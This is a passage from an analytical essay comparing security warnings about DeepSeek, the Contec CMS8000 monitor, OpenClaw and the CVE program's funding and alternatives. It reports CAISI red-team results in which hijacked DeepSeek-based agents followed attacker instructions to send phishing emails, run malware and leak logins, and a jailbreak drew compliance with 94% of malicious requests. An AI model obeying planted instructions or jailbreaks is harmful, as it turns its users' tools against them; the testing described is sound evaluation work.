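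The rest of the case is technical. The iPhone app sent some device data unencrypted, used an outdated encryption method and had encryption keys written into its code. The Android app did not properly check that it was connected to the right server and was vulnerable to two known attacks, StrandHogg and Janus. Security analysts had also found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

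The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 30 September 2025. CAISI is part of NIST, the institute that runs the NVD. In simulated tasks, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

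Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models and did not test DeepSeek's own service. NÚKIB's warning does not apply to DeepSeek's open models if they run locally and can't contact the company's servers, which is almost exactly the use that CAISI tested. The two agencies therefore objected to different things. If a Czech hospital ran a DeepSeek model on an isolated server, NÚKIB's warning would not apply, but the model would still have the weaknesses that CAISI measured. For someone using the app, NÚKIB's concerns apply in full, but CAISI's percentages may not, because DeepSeek can add filters to its own service.

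### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made hospital monitor that displays heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. In January 2025 CISA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that it contained a backdoor. The product contains no AI, but the dispute that followed was also about whether a function was hidden, careless or malicious.

After receiving a report from an outside researcher, CISA tested three versions of the monitor's software. According to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), the monitor tried to connect to a fixed internet address registered to a university. If it found files there, it copied them over its own programs without checking where they came from, so whoever controlled the address could take over the monitor. CISA also tested the monitor on a simulated network with an invented patient, and it began sending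 the patient's data to the same address as soon as it started up.

CISA thought it very unlikely that the function was just a crude way to install updates. It did not verify the files or record which versions it had installed, and a hospital could not tell what software was running afterwards. Contec sent CISA two trial patches in late 2024. The second left the network connection off at startup, but the suspect function turned it on again.

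The security company Claroty bought a monitor, examined its software and disagreed about the motive. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that Contec printed the address in its manuals and told hospitals to give it to their own central monitoring server. On a network set up that way, the data would stay inside the hospital. Contec's mistake was to choose an address that belongs to somebody else on the public internet, so a monitor on any other network might send patient data to a stranger. Claroty called this an insecure design but still considered it very dangerous. Its researchers had used it to take control of a monitor in a 2022 demonstration.

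Claroty has the better explanation, since someone hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to print its address in the manual. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) defines a backdoor as hidden functionality that "device users are not told about". Contec had told users about the address, though it had not clearly told them that patient data could leave the hospital. However, the manual doesn't prove that nobody intended to misuse the function, and Claroty says only that a hidden backdoor is unlikely.

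CISA's revised advisory of 25 February, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, credits Claroty with reporting a second, very similar function, CVE-2025-1204. CISA classified both functions as hidden functionality and gave them the same severity scores, but added the word "backdoor" only to the heading of the first. It also explained that the first function runs when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu, which makes it more plausible that the function is a badly built update feature.

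The disagreement made little difference to what hospitals had to do. CISA recommended taking the monitors off the network or blocking the addresses, and Claroty recommended blocking the same addresses and replacing the monitors unless Contec changed the software. In July 2025 Contec released a patch that removed networking altogether. The flaw that sent out patient data has its own ID, CVE-2025-0683, so unexpected data collection can qualify for a CVE Record. The case for a record was easier to make here than for the hidden marker in Claude Code, because medical data could reach an outsider.

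### The warnings compared

| | CNCERT on OpenClaw | NÚKIB on DeepSeek | CAISI on DeepSeek | CISA and FDA on Contec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others reproduce the finding? | Largely, since the code is open | The app's flaws, yes; the risk from the state, no | Largely, but some tests are private | Yes, and Claroty reproduced much of it |
| Version range | None reported | None | Three named models | All versions |
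| Fix | Patches and stricter settings | None, though isolated open models are exempt | None | None at first; later a patch that removed networking |
| Identifier | None reported, although CVE IDs existed | None | None | CVE IDs |
| Maker's chance to answer | None reported | None recorded | None recorded | Contec sent two trial patches |
| Like treatment of domestic products | Later guidelines covered Chinese cloud providers | No comparison with Czech or other products | American models took the same tests | American products get CVE IDs too, but the use of "backdoor" is hard to compare |

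The Contec warning is the most useful to an administrator, even though "backdoor" is probably the wrong word for the flaw it describes. It includes identifiers, affected versions, and evidence detailed enough for Claroty to challenge that description. NÚKIB's warning includes the fewest of these details. Even the NVDB, in its warning about a "backdoor" in Claude Code, gave a version range and told users they could upgrade.

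Some of NÚKIB's findings could have gone through the ordinary CVE system. A missing certificate check in an Android app is a familiar kind of bug, and a CNA could give it an ID and list the affected versions. DeepSeek could then fix it, and anyone could test the new version.

NÚKIB's objection to Chinese law would remain even if DeepSeek fixed every bug, because a software update can't change which government can demand the data on a company's servers. In September 2025 NÚKIB issued a broader warning about technology that sends data to China or allows remote administration from there. It said that regulated organisations had to take the threat into account, but that the warning was not a ban. This rule is more consistent than singling out one company, because it depends on where the data goes.

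A Chinese agency could make a similar argument about American AI services, whose makers must obey American law. NÚKIB would presumably answer that China lacks independent judicial review and has repeatedly attacked Czech networks. Those are serious reasons for a Czech ministry to avoid the service, but they concern trust between governments, so they belong in decisions about purchasing and data protection. The staff of a vulnerability database can't test them, and a CNA has no special knowledge of them.

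### What would count as political influence

A warning about a foreign product does not by itself show political influence, since most countries import much of their software. Better evidence would be a written order from politicians about whose products to examine, or harsher language for a foreign product than for a domestic one that behaves the same way. An agency would also raise suspicion if it kept an accusation after the basis for it was gone, or altered its records, as CNNVD did with its publication dates.

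There is direct evidence of political influence on CAISI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only three models, all from DeepSeek, which can't support a conclusion that broad. Five months earlier, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) had called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security.

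Politics therefore influenced what CAISI tested and how the government presented the results, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed the measurements. CAISI also worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies on data from a public hacking competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. CAISI reported that they succeeded at least once against all 13 leading models. A later CAISI evaluation found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models. This suggests that the weakness depends at least partly on how a company trains a model, not only on the company's country.

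The 12-fold figure still needs some caution because CAISI's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, and 12 times a very small risk can still be small. The hijacked DeepSeek agents did damage in the simulation, so the result is worth acting on, but developers need those rates to decide how much protection to add.

The evidence that politics influenced CISA's warning about the Contec monitor is weak. CISA kept the word "backdoor" after Claroty's reply, and used it for only one of two similar functions. But it had given technical reasons for its suspicion, it credited Claroty, and it did not accuse the Chinese government in either document. An overcautious agency might have done the same with an American monitor. The best test would be to find a CISA warning about an American medical device with a similar fixed address and compare the wording.

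NÚKIB is open about the role of politics in its decision, since it treats a company's legal environment as part of the risk. Its reasoning is harder to check because it relies partly on classified information. NÚKIB also cites measures by ten other countries and territories as proof that the concerns are objective, but this is weak evidence because governments share intelligence and copy each other's decisions.

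### Do agencies simply warn about what their users run?

Agencies might choose which products to warn about mainly by how many people in their country use them. If so, warnings should follow a rise in use, and countries with very different politics should warn about the same product.

OpenClaw fits this explanation well. CNCERT noted that downloads had surged and that major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation of the agent. Twelve days later, CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The warning was therefore awkward for Chinese businesses, and the organizers of a campaign against foreign software would presumably have tried to avoid that.

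Agencies in Thailand and Singapore had similar concerns. Thailand's national CERT, ThaiCERT, passed on the Chinese warning within a week in its *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), and Singapore's CSA published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) in May. ThaiCERT later passed on an American trade publication's report about Claude Code, so it evidently takes useful warnings from both Chinese and American sources.

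How widely the products are used also explains part of the attention to Contec and DeepSeek. Hospitals in the United States and the EU used Contec's monitors, and CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But use alone can't explain NÚKIB's warning. NÚKIB gives no figures for Czech users, and most of the companies it names as users of DeepSeek are Chinese. Its reasons would apply to a Chinese chatbot with far fewer users, but not to a more popular American one.

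The two explanations are compatible. Popularity probably determines much of what agencies notice, while relations between governments affect how agencies describe the danger and whether they recommend a patch or a ban. In these few cases, political influence is clearest when an agency objects to a country's laws and hardest to see when anyone can test the product.

### Who pays for CVE

The US government also funds the CVE program, which supplies most of the shared identifiers. MITRE owns the CVE trademark, according to its *Contacting the CVE Program*. If a foreign maker keeps appealing a CVE decision, the appeal will eventually reach either CISA, a US government agency, or MITRE, which CISA funds.

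This arrangement nearly failed in April 2025, when MITRE announced that its funding would run out on 16 April. The website would stay online, but MITRE would add no new CVEs after that date, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025). CISA extended the contract late on 15 April, as reported in Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), but only for 11 months.

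CVE's funding now appears more secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reported that CVE had moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. The Board heard in January 2026 that funding would continue well beyond March, but even its members know little about the contract, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. That secrecy makes it hard for other governments to judge how secure the funding is or what conditions come with it.

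Some American politicians want to give the program a firmer basis in law. DiMolfetta reported in June 2026 on a plan to do this through the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials later warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law might protect the funding, but it would also tie the program more closely to the American government.

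CISA has meanwhile concentrated on the quality of records. Experts were sceptical of its September 2026 plan because it did not deal with the software identifiers that scanners use, and because CISA had not released the baseline figures for measuring progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Both problems affect whether a user in Prague or Bangkok can find an affected product, though neither has much to do with geopolitics.

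The catalogue is under American control, but it lists many flaws in AI products from the American companies Microsoft and Anthropic. The known disputes over Ray, curl and Claude Code did not depend on the product's nationality either. The bigger risk so far has been that a budget decision in Washington could interrupt a service used worldwide.

### European alternatives and conflicting labels

The funding scare spurred several alternatives. A member of the CVE Board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to continue MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's response centre, CIRCL, launched the GCVE scheme, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. ENISA launched the EU Vulnerability Database, partly because the EU's NIS2 directive had required it to build such a database since 2022.

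GCVE is a decentralised way to number vulnerabilities. Participating organisations can assign IDs without asking a central body. Each organisation has its own number, and zero stands for the CVE Program. The OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-32046 is therefore also GCVE-0-2026-32046.

Such copies do not create a new dispute about the flaw, because everyone still refers to the same record. But they can become outdated, as the advisory about Ray's optional login did, and a company that checks only the copy may rely on an ID that the CVE Program has rejected.

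Independent numbering could have a larger effect. If the CVE Program refused a researcher's request for an ID, the researcher could get one from another organisation that thought the flaw deserved it. This would weaken a supplier's power to keep a flaw out of every catalogue. It would also let researchers look for the organisation most likely to agree with them, which would be a poor way to settle whether a jailbreak or a hidden marker is a vulnerability.

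Records with the formal Disputed tag might even become rarer, because people who lost an argument in one system could publish in another instead of continuing to argue. But conflicting labels would probably become more common. One database might call a function a backdoor, another might call it a bug, and a third might leave it out. This is most likely for AI products, where organisations already disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, told The Register that "split-standards" would defeat CVE's purpose of providing one reference for each flaw.

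Databases can share an ID for a flaw and still disagree about it. The NVD, Red Hat and GitHub gave three different scores to one Claude Code flaw, but readers could compare them because all three used the same CVE ID. Separate databases would do much less harm if they linked their entries in the same way, including entries for flaws that another database had refused. An administrator could then see that two organisations disagreed about one function, instead of mistaking their entries for two different flaws.
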